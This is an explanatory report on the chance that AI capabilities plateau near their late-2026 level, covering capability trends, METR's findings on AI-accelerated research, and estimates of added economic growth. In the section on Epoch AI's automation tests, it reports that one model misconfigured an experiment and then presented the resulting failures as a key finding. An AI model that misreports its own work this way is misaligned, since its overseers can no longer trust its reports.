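# A Plateau of Powerful but Non-Transformative AI, and What It Would Mean for Long-Term Causes

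## What is meant by a plateau of powerful but non-transformative AI?

A plateau of powerful but non-transformative AI is a possible future in which the best AI systems improve little for a decade or more, while existing tools continue to spread through offices, hospitals, laboratories and government departments. AI is useful almost everywhere in this future but changes the world less than the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Much writing about the long-term future of AI deals with the opposite case, in which progress continues or speeds up until machines do most of the thinking that people do now. The plateau matters mostly to people who plan decades ahead. A foundation that funds vaccine research or a campaign for political reform needs to consider how AI will help that work if no far better AI arrives to take it over.

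### The main terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the world are comparable to or larger than those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends only on a system's effects, not its capability, so a highly capable system that nobody used would not qualify.

Discussions of "powerful AI" often conflate capability, diffusion and impact. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone uses it well, whether or not anyone does. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into regular use by firms, public bodies and households. Impact is the resulting change in output, jobs, health and so on. For example, a model that reads chest scans as well as a radiologist has that capability on the day it is released. It diffuses when regulators allow hospitals to buy it and they do so. The impact comes later still, when patients get treatment sooner.

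Even professionals can easily miss the distinction. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a set of imagined futures that the UK Government Office for Science wrote for civil servants. It updates a 2023 exercise that included the effect on jobs in its score for adoption. The office now scores the two separately to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects employment.

A plateau is a period of a decade or more in which the best AI systems gain little in capability, though products built on them keep improving. The most common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the nonprofit AI evaluator METR keeps up to date, tracks this measure on more than a hundred software tasks. A 50% time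 horizon of four hours means that the system should succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a human expert four hours. The system itself usually takes much less time.

A long-horizon cause is work for the public good whose main benefits should arrive ten years or more after someone spends the money. A bottleneck is a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits how fast or cheap the whole process can become. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, and two of those years go on analysis and paperwork, then AI that does both in an afternoon still leaves eight years. Bottlenecks can remain even when AI is very capable. In the most extreme future that GO-Science describes, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and clinical trials go much faster, but the trials still limit the supply of new drugs.

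### The published scenarios closest to a plateau

The two most detailed descriptions of such a plateau come from official bodies, and neither gives probabilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four possible futures, based on evidence up to October 2025.

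In the lowest of the four scenarios, Progress Stalls, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They handle short, clearly scoped tasks in text, speech, images and video, answer factual questions well and manage some university mathematics. They also still produce false statements, lose track of longer tasks and largely fail to learn new skills after release, so people have to write detailed prompts and check the results. The scenario describes use only in general terms, with existing abilities continuing to spread and developers continuing to build applications. Progress stalls because current methods reach a limit. Larger models and more training stop bringing improvements, or data, computing power or money run short, and nobody invents anything on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models.

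Hobbs and colleagues compare this with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag near the speed of sound made faster flight impractical. The comparison is also good because air travel kept growing for decades afterwards at the same speed.

In Progress Slows, AI is more capable than in the stall scenario. In 2030 it reasons at a researcher's level on well-structured problems in mathematics and science, finishes well-scoped tasks that take a person hours or days, and can deal with people in simple ways on a user's behalf. It remains weak at learning on the job, and robots stay mostly in controlled places such as warehouses. People define the tasks and review the important decisions. This scenario also gives no level of use and describes AI only as an often useful assistant. Progress slows gradually because researchers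 have already made the easy discoveries, each increase in scale brings smaller gains, and investors respond to the lower returns. The historical parallel is antibiotics, where discovery was rapid from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed sharply. The OECD rates AI on nine abilities, with 5 being roughly human level. Every score is 2 or 3 in the stall scenario, and four of the nine are one point higher in Progress Slows.

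GO-Science describes two scenarios of slow AI progress, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, with almost the same technology. In both, AI by 2030 outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software engineering and cybersecurity. It writes nearly all code, supports scientific advances and does well-scoped tasks about as well as a competent human assistant. It falls short on original insight, open-ended tasks and retaining skills learned after release, and skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and sensitive judgement calls. Progress slows after 2028 in both scenarios. In Slow Burn, the causes are limited computing power, the limits of current designs and a lack of good data on specialised work. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes computing power scarce.

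The two futures differ in how AI is used. Slow Burn scores 1 out of 5 for adoption, the lowest mark. Many people use AI, but law, public opposition and doubts about reliability limit what it is allowed to do, and deep use is concentrated in well-resourced firms in finance, technology, professional services and life sciences. Growth barely changes, and job losses fall mainly on junior staff. Open Frontier scores 3. Cheap open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, let firms adapt AI to their own needs, and firms often give it wide access. Productivity rises considerably, the most exposed sectors lay off many people, and AI-enabled cyberattacks mostly outpace defences. Because both futures score 1 for capability, nearly all of this difference comes from how far AI spreads and who controls the models.

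### The OECD ceiling and what happened next

The stall scenario included an estimate of AI's level in 2030 that is now out of date. Hobbs and colleagues assumed that AI would level off at double the longest 50% time horizon then on record for software tasks, which was 137 minutes. Doubling it gives a little over four and a half hours, which they list as four.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had passed it before the paper appeared. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts that model's horizon at about five hours in January 2026. GO-Science gives a horizon of twelve hours for February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared.

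| Source of the figure | 50% time horizon, software tasks |
|---|---|
| Progress Stalls, level in 2030 (Hobbs and colleagues) | 4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 (Cotra) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (Cotra) | about 12 hours |
| Progress Slows, level in 2030 (Hobbs and colleagues) | 48 hours |

Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the twelve-hour figure literally, because the test contains few very long tasks and the human times for many of those are guesses. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, though even the lower bound is above the OECD ceiling. The jump also doesn't seem to be a quirk of the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so systems can advance through that range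 with little improvement in ability. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, and both four and twelve hours are well outside it.

AI may also be outpacing Progress Slows, at least in software. The scenario's level for 2030 is two days, which means 48 hours of human work, since the paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes and therefore a day as 24 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If a work week is forty hours, that is eight hours short of the 2030 level. The comparison is loose, because the figure is second-hand and METR has meanwhile added much longer tasks to its test. It also covers only software, the field in which AI is strongest.

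A freeze at the end of 2026 would therefore leave the world with much better AI than the OECD stall. Comparing the freeze with the UK pair is harder. GO-Science stresses that even its lowest capability score means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026, but public models now seem to meet one concrete marker it gives for that level, completing software tasks that would take an experienced person days.

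### The baseline: public models of late 2026

From here on, "the plateau" means that AI capabilities stay at the level of the models publicly available in late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Unreleased models do not count.

These models do best in coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, works well there because a program can check each answer. The models do worse where success is vague or slow to confirm. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast gains that are also becoming harder to measure. In the same tests, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains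 Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

Even in technical work, benchmarks probably overstate what the models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark figures with data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon predicted from benchmarks was 33 times the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. Naam's figures imply real horizons of around twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the benchmark horizons are estimated from another capability index and Anthropic has released no comparable data. But the direction of the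 gap fits Hong's result, and it matters for long-term causes, where good results are often slow to confirm and no program can check them.

### If frozen tools change most work anyway

If AI capabilities stopped improving in December 2026, but the tools kept spreading for thirty years until nearly every clerk, nurse, engineer and teacher worked differently by 2056, would AI still count as non-transformative?

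The definition doesn't require better models, so AI tools that stopped improving could in principle still become transformative through wider use alone. GO-Science makes the related point that transformative effects could arrive well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can.

Changing most people's work is not enough to make AI transformative. Computers and the internet changed office work between about 1980 and 2010, but few people would rank them beside the industrial revolution, which ended a very long era in which ordinary incomes hardly grew. Whether AI is transformative depends on how large its effect is. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year for thirty years would leave an economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain but far smaller than the industrial revolution's.

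So the thirty-year case is a plateau throughout, but it is non-transformative only until the effects reach that historic size, if they ever do, because "plateau" describes capability and "non-transformative" describes impact.

Of the official scenarios, GO-Science's outlook to 2040 for Slow Burn comes closest to this case. If the obstacles to adoption persist, AI's economic effect could stay modest, like that of information technology in the 1990s. If reliability and public trust improve and organisations learn to reorganise their work around AI, productivity could rise much further, and more people could lose their jobs. A freeze might also end before thirty years have passed, since developers in Slow Burn keep looking for new designs. GO-Science warns that a quiet period could leave institutions less ready for a sudden breakthrough.

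### Investment crashes and bans

A plateau is a stall in what AI systems can do. It differs from a collapse in investment or enthusiasm, though one can cause the other. Hobbs and colleagues list a drastic fall in investment among the possible causes of a stall, but they also allow for one in which technical limits hold back progress while investment continues and the public is content. "AI winter" is the field's name for past periods when disappointment led to steep cuts in funding, and Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* includes a new one among its five scenarios.

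A market crash need not hurt AI users. In Slow Burn, the market falls in 2028 and many start-ups fail, but the large technology companies survive and UK growth slows for a time without a recession. Developers then compete on price and put more effort into products built on their existing models, which makes AI affordable for more users. A deeper crash might make AI less affordable if it closed data centres and raised the cost of running the models.

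A plateau is different from a halt to AI use. A ban or a mass boycott would stop diffusion but leave capability intact, whereas most of the change in a plateau comes from diffusion. In the appliedAI Institute's "Plateau" scenario, for example, capabilities improve only marginally and the main changes come from adopting existing ones. A plateau is compatible with partial halts. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI and some organisations keep it out of health care, schools and criminal justice, while banks and software firms continue to use it.

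## Is a plateau still plausible?

A plateau is still plausible, but the evidence from autumn 2026 makes it less likely than it looked a year earlier. Progress has sped up on the tasks researchers can measure well, and AI probably accounts for much of the speedup at one leading developer. The case for a plateau now rests mainly on abilities that the usual tests measure badly.

### The pace of progress in late 2026

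The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. According to an Epoch AI data insight from September 2026, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On November 11, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate, but GPT-6 Astra was still tied for the top score on October 23, less than three weeks earlier (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within days, so the gain was not limited to one company.

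The exact size of the jump is somewhat uncertain. Scores on the index can change after publication. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave that model 166, three points less than the later figure. The index also depends on tests with clear answers. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had clearly accelerated since the first reasoning models of 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

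METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. For the assessment, a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

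The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's two explanations for this drop: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The result also depends on models that the public had not seen. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

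If companies already hold models stronger than any they have released, publicly available models would keep improving for a while even if all research stopped today. A plateau slightly above the level of late 2026 is therefore more likely than one exactly at that level.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that to meet the threshold, one year must bring as much progress as two would at the baseline pace, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce still more acceleration. The policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Anthropic relied on an expected doubling, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models rather than what it had observed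 from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

The announcement is partly a forecast, from a company that was preparing to sell shares and had reasons to appear to be progressing quickly. But METR, which took no payment for its work, reached a similar view of the recent past in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finding it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, the private version of Anthropic's risk report implied a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

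### Could the acceleration feed on itself?

A doubled pace would matter more if it kept rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the doubling to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate but overall progress is twice as fast, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. For example, if algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress, they must now be improving three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it.

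Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which means that the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour:

pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute growing as before, making discovery two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. If better AI then speeds up research further, a simple extrapolation puts superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

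That extrapolation is fragile, because Cotra did not see the redacted evidence and a different balance between labour and compute would change the result a lot. The acceleration could also end. In the model, each discovery takes more work than the last, so progress would slow if AI's contribution stopped growing. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but a year is short compared with the decade a plateau has to last. However, losing the acceleration would not be enough to cause a plateau, since progress would only return towards its earlier rate, which was already fast.

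### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Perhaps the best evidence that something is still missing comes from Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own staff. For the October round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) tested six models on eleven tasks, including graphic design, research planning and short articles. People graded the results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

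Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. They may have met the easier requirements, so this score does not mean they are two-thirds of the way to automation. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a cluttered chart.

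The November round included newer models, which also fell short. Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to check its own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on the capabilities index, so the index does not measure this difference in performance well.

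The same study gives evidence against a plateau. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% to about 82% in a month. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try. Eleven tasks at one research group are too few to establish a trend, but the results show no sign of a stall.

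Freelance work shows a similar mix of low scores and fast gains. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI's work with a professional's on real paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI system matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Claude Fable 5, which is older than the models in Epoch's study, has since reached 15.8%. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and says its remaining gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer come from simple errors.

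### Abilities that present training may not produce

Several of these weaknesses may stem from how developers train models. A standard language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay the same after release. It can use notes and earlier messages during a task, but it doesn't build up skill over months as a new employee does. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether AI gets better at a complex board game by playing it. The first results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience.

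The best reply comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the system has to work out for itself what to do in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9%, and the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The model is clearly learning, though over a much shorter period than a job. Developers could also retrain models often on workplace records, which might provide much of the benefit that people get from learning on the job.

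Long, open-ended work poses a different problem, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts with clear results. In July 2026, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gave the example of an AI learning to run a café, which might have to run 100,000 at a loss before it could run one at a profit. Simulated cafés could help, but only if they resembled real ones closely enough. Still, skills learned on checkable tasks seem to carry over to other work to some extent. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold, even though it includes architectural drawings and animations, which no program can easily judge.

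### Hill climbing and rare ideas

The case for a stall depends most on whether AI can supply the ideas that AI research needs. Ord distinguishes hill climbing, which means trying many changes to a known design and keeping those that raise a score, from rare creative ideas that change what researchers are trying to build. His examples of rare ideas are connectionism (getting intelligence from networks of simple connected units) and the idea that intelligence is a form of compression. Present models may manage hill climbing, but in Ord's view they had not shown that they could produce the rarer kind of idea.

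METR's findings are consistent with two possibilities. If hill climbing is enough, AI can keep speeding up its own development. If the next large advance needs a rare idea, fast progress in 2026 would make the plateau arrive earlier, because AI would exhaust the improvements to present designs sooner and progress would then stall until someone had that idea.

One reply is that AI could shorten the wait between big ideas even if people supply all of them. Human researchers at these companies can test a strange idea much faster when AI writes the code and runs the experiments. This seems right, but the argument is weaker if the bottleneck is noticing which questions to ask, as Ord suspects.

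Another reply is based on AI's progress in mathematics. Ord was impressed when AI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, by connecting two areas that mathematicians had not known to be related. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems. Ord answers that choosing good questions and founding new fields, as Claude Shannon did with information theory, takes more than proving statements that someone else has written down. Hong's finding that models reuse existing ideas supports Ord's view of what AI does today. But it doesn't show that further progress requires more than reuse, and nobody knows how far present designs can go.

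### The case for several more decades

Ord also argues that transformative AI could be decades away because AI has repeatedly gone from failing a benchmark to mastering it, only for another weakness to appear. There may be one more layer of ability to master, or there may be ten. The best reply is that tests such as Epoch's start from real jobs, so they depend less on guessing which benchmark will be the last. Scores on these tests are rising too. But work at an AI research group such as Epoch is a narrow sample of human work.

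AI progress could also plateau because its inputs are limited. Computing power for AI grew quickly in part because companies spent more and moved existing chips to AI. Neither can go on forever, and new chip factories take years to build. Human writing is also limited, since each year's books and papers add little to what already exists. METR's finding that compute did not cause the recent speed-up only somewhat weakens this argument. In Cotra's model, experiments need computing power as much as labour, so slower growth in compute would still hold back research.

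If larger models have not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, that would suggest the field needs conceptual breakthroughs, which could take a very long time. This is a good reason to take very late arrival dates seriously, but it is little help in estimating how likely larger models are to fall short by then.

A plateau could result from technical limits, a loss of investment, policy, or shortages of inputs such as chips, electricity and data, and these causes can work together. Linford (2026) reports in *AI data center limits pass as voters reshape the buildout* that US voters approved about 38 of 44 limits on data centres in November, and that Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect 45% of planned US capacity.

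### Forecasts of late arrival

Forecasters usually give dates for highly capable AI and rarely ask about a plateau. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviewed the main forecasting methods. The most recent large expert survey it could cite in early 2026 was Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends gave central dates in the 2030s. Ord's estimate, from July 2026, is newer but is one person's view.

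| Who, and when | Event | Even odds that it comes after |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Sarma and colleagues) | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Sarma and colleagues) | Full automation of labour, including actual use | 2116 |
| Toby Ord, July 2026 | AI that could take over the world and at least double scientific progress | 2038 |

Ord's 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a century. If the remaining probability is split equally above and below the interval, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance of an even later date. The survey dates are unstable, since the first fell by 13 years between surveys a year apart, and different wordings of the same question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. The researchers also answered before reasoning models existed. All three forecasts predate METR's assessment, and Mowshowitz reports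 that the assessment moved many people towards earlier dates.

### A reasonable range, and what could change it in 2027

Late arrival of transformative AI is more likely than a plateau, because AI could improve steadily for twenty years without transforming the world. One way to estimate the chance of a plateau is to multiply the probability that transformative AI doesn't arrive by the end of 2036 by the share of those futures in which progress nearly stops soon and stays stopped.

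Ord's median implies a slightly better than even chance of no arrival by then. Someone who gives a lot of weight to METR's results might put the chance at one in four. The share of those futures with a real plateau is harder to judge, but it should be well below half, because slower progress is a much more ordinary outcome than ten years of almost none. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the capabilities index longer than any other model, but for far less than a decade. A share between a tenth and a third gives an overall probability of roughly 3% to 20% for a plateau that starts near the present level. Including plateaus that begin a few years later, with better models, would raise the range to perhaps 5% to 30%. These figures are judgements, and no survey or model supports them directly.

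The capabilities index is the simplest measure to watch in 2027. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, the best score would reach about 188 by November 2027, and at double that rate it would reach about 202. A best score below 180 then would suggest a stall, unless the tests had become too easy to measure further gains. That is a real risk, because GPT-6 Astra already scores 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

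Results on real work would therefore be stronger evidence. If new models still failed Epoch's open-ended tasks at the end of 2027 and still learned little from repeated play, while their benchmark scores kept rising, Ord's view would look stronger. If they passed, a probability near the bottom of the range would make more sense. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should also revise long timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research.

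Another check is the trend in time horizons, which were doubling about every three and a half months in March 2026. *METR Time Horizons* listed three possibilities at the time, at least one of which had to be true: AI would max out the benchmarks without becoming generally capable, the pace would slow sharply in 2026 or 2027, or AI would match people across the board by the late 2020s. A sharp slowdown in 2027 while companies were still spending heavily would be the clearest evidence so far of technical limits. If spending had also collapsed, the slowdown would be weaker evidence of such limits and might end when the money returned.

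Any slowdown would probably show up late. Public scores reflect research from months earlier, and Anthropic has admitted that it noticed a past acceleration only after it had happened. One flat year would justify an estimate near the top of the range or somewhat above it, and two flat years with spending still high would justify a much higher one.

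## How much would such AI add to the economy, and how quickly?

If AI stayed at its late-2026 level, the spread of existing tools could add roughly 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year to economic growth for about two decades. The economy would end up 5% to 17% larger than otherwise, and growth would then return to its old rate. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much of the world's work AI will eventually do. Economists disagree much less about how much AI helps with a single task.

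### The task-based model

Economists usually estimate the effect of AI by treating each job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses the example of a nurse, who draws blood, bathes patients, records vital signs, orders supplies and writes discharge instructions. AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help with the instructions and may take over the ordering. The gain to the whole economy depends on how much work AI can help with, how often people use it for that work and how much each use saves.

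Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, reduce this to a product of three numbers:

productivity gain ≈ m × d × a

Here m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, with each task weighted by its share of total wages. The variable d is how far AI has spread across those tasks, so if lawyers use AI for one contract review in five, d is 0.2 for contract reviews. The variable a is the gain each time someone uses AI, expressed as a natural logarithm, so 0.30 means about 35% more output at the same cost.

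In the paper's modest scenario, m is 0.2, d is 0.2 and a is 0.30 in 2030. AI does or helps with 4% of all work, and the gain is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.012, or 1.2%. Average wages would rise by 1.2% once firms had bought all the equipment that AI makes worthwhile. Total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) would rise by less, because AI lowers the cost only of tasks that people do. Labour earns about 60% of income in the United States, so productivity would rise by 0.6 × 1.2%, or about 0.7%.

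GDP rises by more than that because firms also invest more. Half of the AI use in this scenario is full automation, which replaces workers' time with computing power and other equipment, and the capital stock ends up 2.3% larger. Capital earns the other 40% of income, so the pieces add up as follows:

extra GDP ≈ 0.7% + (0.4 × 2.3%) ≈ 1.6%

This is about ten months of ordinary growth. In 2030 the economy grows by 2.4% instead of 2.0%, and unemployment is 0.1 percentage points higher. Anthropic compares the effect to that of the internet.

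The paper also includes a substantial scenario, in which GDP is 8% higher in 2030, and an extreme one, in which it is 32% higher. Both assume that AI can do much more by then, so neither describes a plateau. The paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios.

### The same formula on a plateau

The modest scenario ends in 2030, so the following illustration applies the formula to a longer period. It holds m and a fixed because the models no longer improve. Over twenty years, d rises from 0.1, the paper's estimate for mid-2026, to 1, which means people use AI every time it can help. The gain per use is 0.35, or about 42% more output at the same cost.

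added growth per year ≈ m × (1 − 0.1) × 0.35 ÷ 20

| m | Where the value comes from | Total gain after twenty years | Added growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Tasks on which people already made significant use of AI in late 2025 | 5% | 0.2 points |
| 0.30 | Middle of published ratings of what AI can do | 10% | 0.5 points |
| 0.50 | Near the top of those ratings | 17% | 0.8 points |

The lowest value of m is probably too low. It comes from data on a single assistant, Claude, with assistive use given half weight and tasks on which few people used AI excluded. The upper limit in the model is 0.62, the share of workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs. The middle row is therefore a better guess than the first. But a d of 1 is on the high side, since some people will always prefer to do a task themselves, and some employers will never allow AI to be used for it.

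Annual US output is a little over $30 trillion, so the gain in the middle row would be worth about $3 trillion a year at the economy's present size. That would pay for a lot of medical research and foreign aid, though it could all be spent on other things.

The table assumes that AI helps workers rather than replacing them. If half of AI's uses were full automation, as in the modest scenario, and firms could easily get the capital they needed, GDP growth in the middle row would rise by about 0.7 points a year. More of the income would then go to the owners of that capital.

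The gain per use is also very uncertain. Korinek and colleagues take values of 0.30 to 0.45 from field trials and from firms that adopted AI early. An estimate based on conversations with Claude is 1.6, meaning people finish tasks about five times as fast. Both estimates could be right. Suppose drafting takes a third of the time spent on a report, and the rest goes on interviews, checking and meetings. If AI makes drafting five times faster, the whole report takes 73% as long as before, a gain of about 0.31.

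Firms could still reorganise the other two-thirds of that work after the models stopped improving, so the gain per use might keep rising on a plateau, even though the illustration holds it fixed. If it reached 0.80, the figure for 2030 in the extreme scenario, the bottom row of the table would rise to 1.9 points a year. A gain that large seems unlikely without better models, but some increase above 0.35 is quite plausible, especially as the field trials mostly used much older AI.

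Once d reaches 1, this source of growth runs out. The economy stays larger but doesn't keep growing faster. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calls this a level effect. Past technologies such as electricity and computers mostly had this kind of effect.

### Why other estimates differ

The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US productivity by only 0.71% over ten years, or less than 0.1% a year, AI Frontiers reports. He calls a task easy if it has a clear measure of success, as working out a tax return does. Diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers is hard, and he thinks AI can only imitate what an average person does in such tasks. On this view, AI will change only about 5% of output.

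The distinction still fits the strengths and weaknesses of late-2026 models, since they remain strongest where a program can check the answer. The 5% figure is less convincing. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* uses the same method and finds about twice the effect. The paper, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that GDP will be 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would be without AI, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. In very preliminary work, the group estimates that AI could also reduce US government deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035.

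Arnon and Acemoglu use the same published ratings, which sort tasks by how much of the work AI could do. Tasks in the middle category, where AI could do 50% to 90% of the work, get a score of 0.5. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took this score to mean that AI could do exactly half of the work, and so left these tasks out. Including them raises the exposed share of the economy from 20% to 40%.

Arnon then assumes that only 23% of the exposed work is worth automating, which leaves just under 10% of GDP. This share grows to about 15% over two decades, while the saving in labour costs grows from 25% to 40%. If labour makes up 60% of the cost of this work, the long-run gain is 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.6, or 3.6%, which is close to the published figure for 2075.

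The 23% is the main reason this estimate is so much lower than the plateau illustration. If d stopped at 0.23 in the illustration, the middle row would add less than 0.1 points a year instead of 0.5. The figure comes from research on computer vision, which Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises. Across all the tasks that computer vision could do, automation would save money on only 23% of the work, measured by wages. For example, a small bakery with five bakers could save about $14,000 a year by having a camera check its ingredients, but the custom system would cost far more, so the bakery keeps checking by eye.

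The same research found that the share would rise to as much as 88% if vendors sold one system to a whole industry at competitive prices. Chatbots and coding agents are already sold roughly this way. A bakery doesn't need to train its own language model, and a subscription costs much less than $14,000 a year, so 23% is probably too low for office work. But 88% may be too high for some time, because firms still have to connect the tools to their own records and check the results.

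The "Tool World" scenario that Sytsma (2025) built for the research organisation RAND in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* gives a similar figure to Arnon's for a different reason. In this scenario, AI never replaces workers. Across 1,000 simulations, growth averaged 2.0% a year, against 1.8% without AI, and GDP was 3% higher by 2045. But AI tools raise output in this model only by making human researchers more productive, so it leaves out any gains from a nurse or an accountant working faster. The other estimates count mostly such everyday gains and little or no extra research, so the similar figures don't confirm each other, and the two effects could even add up.

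The next table puts the estimates on a common scale where possible. For the plateau, this means multiplying the earlier growth figures by 0.6 to get total factor productivity.

| Estimate | How much work AI changes | Added productivity growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, as AI Frontiers reports | About 5% of output | Under 0.1 points |
| Arnon | 10% of GDP, rising to 15% | 0.2 points at the peak |
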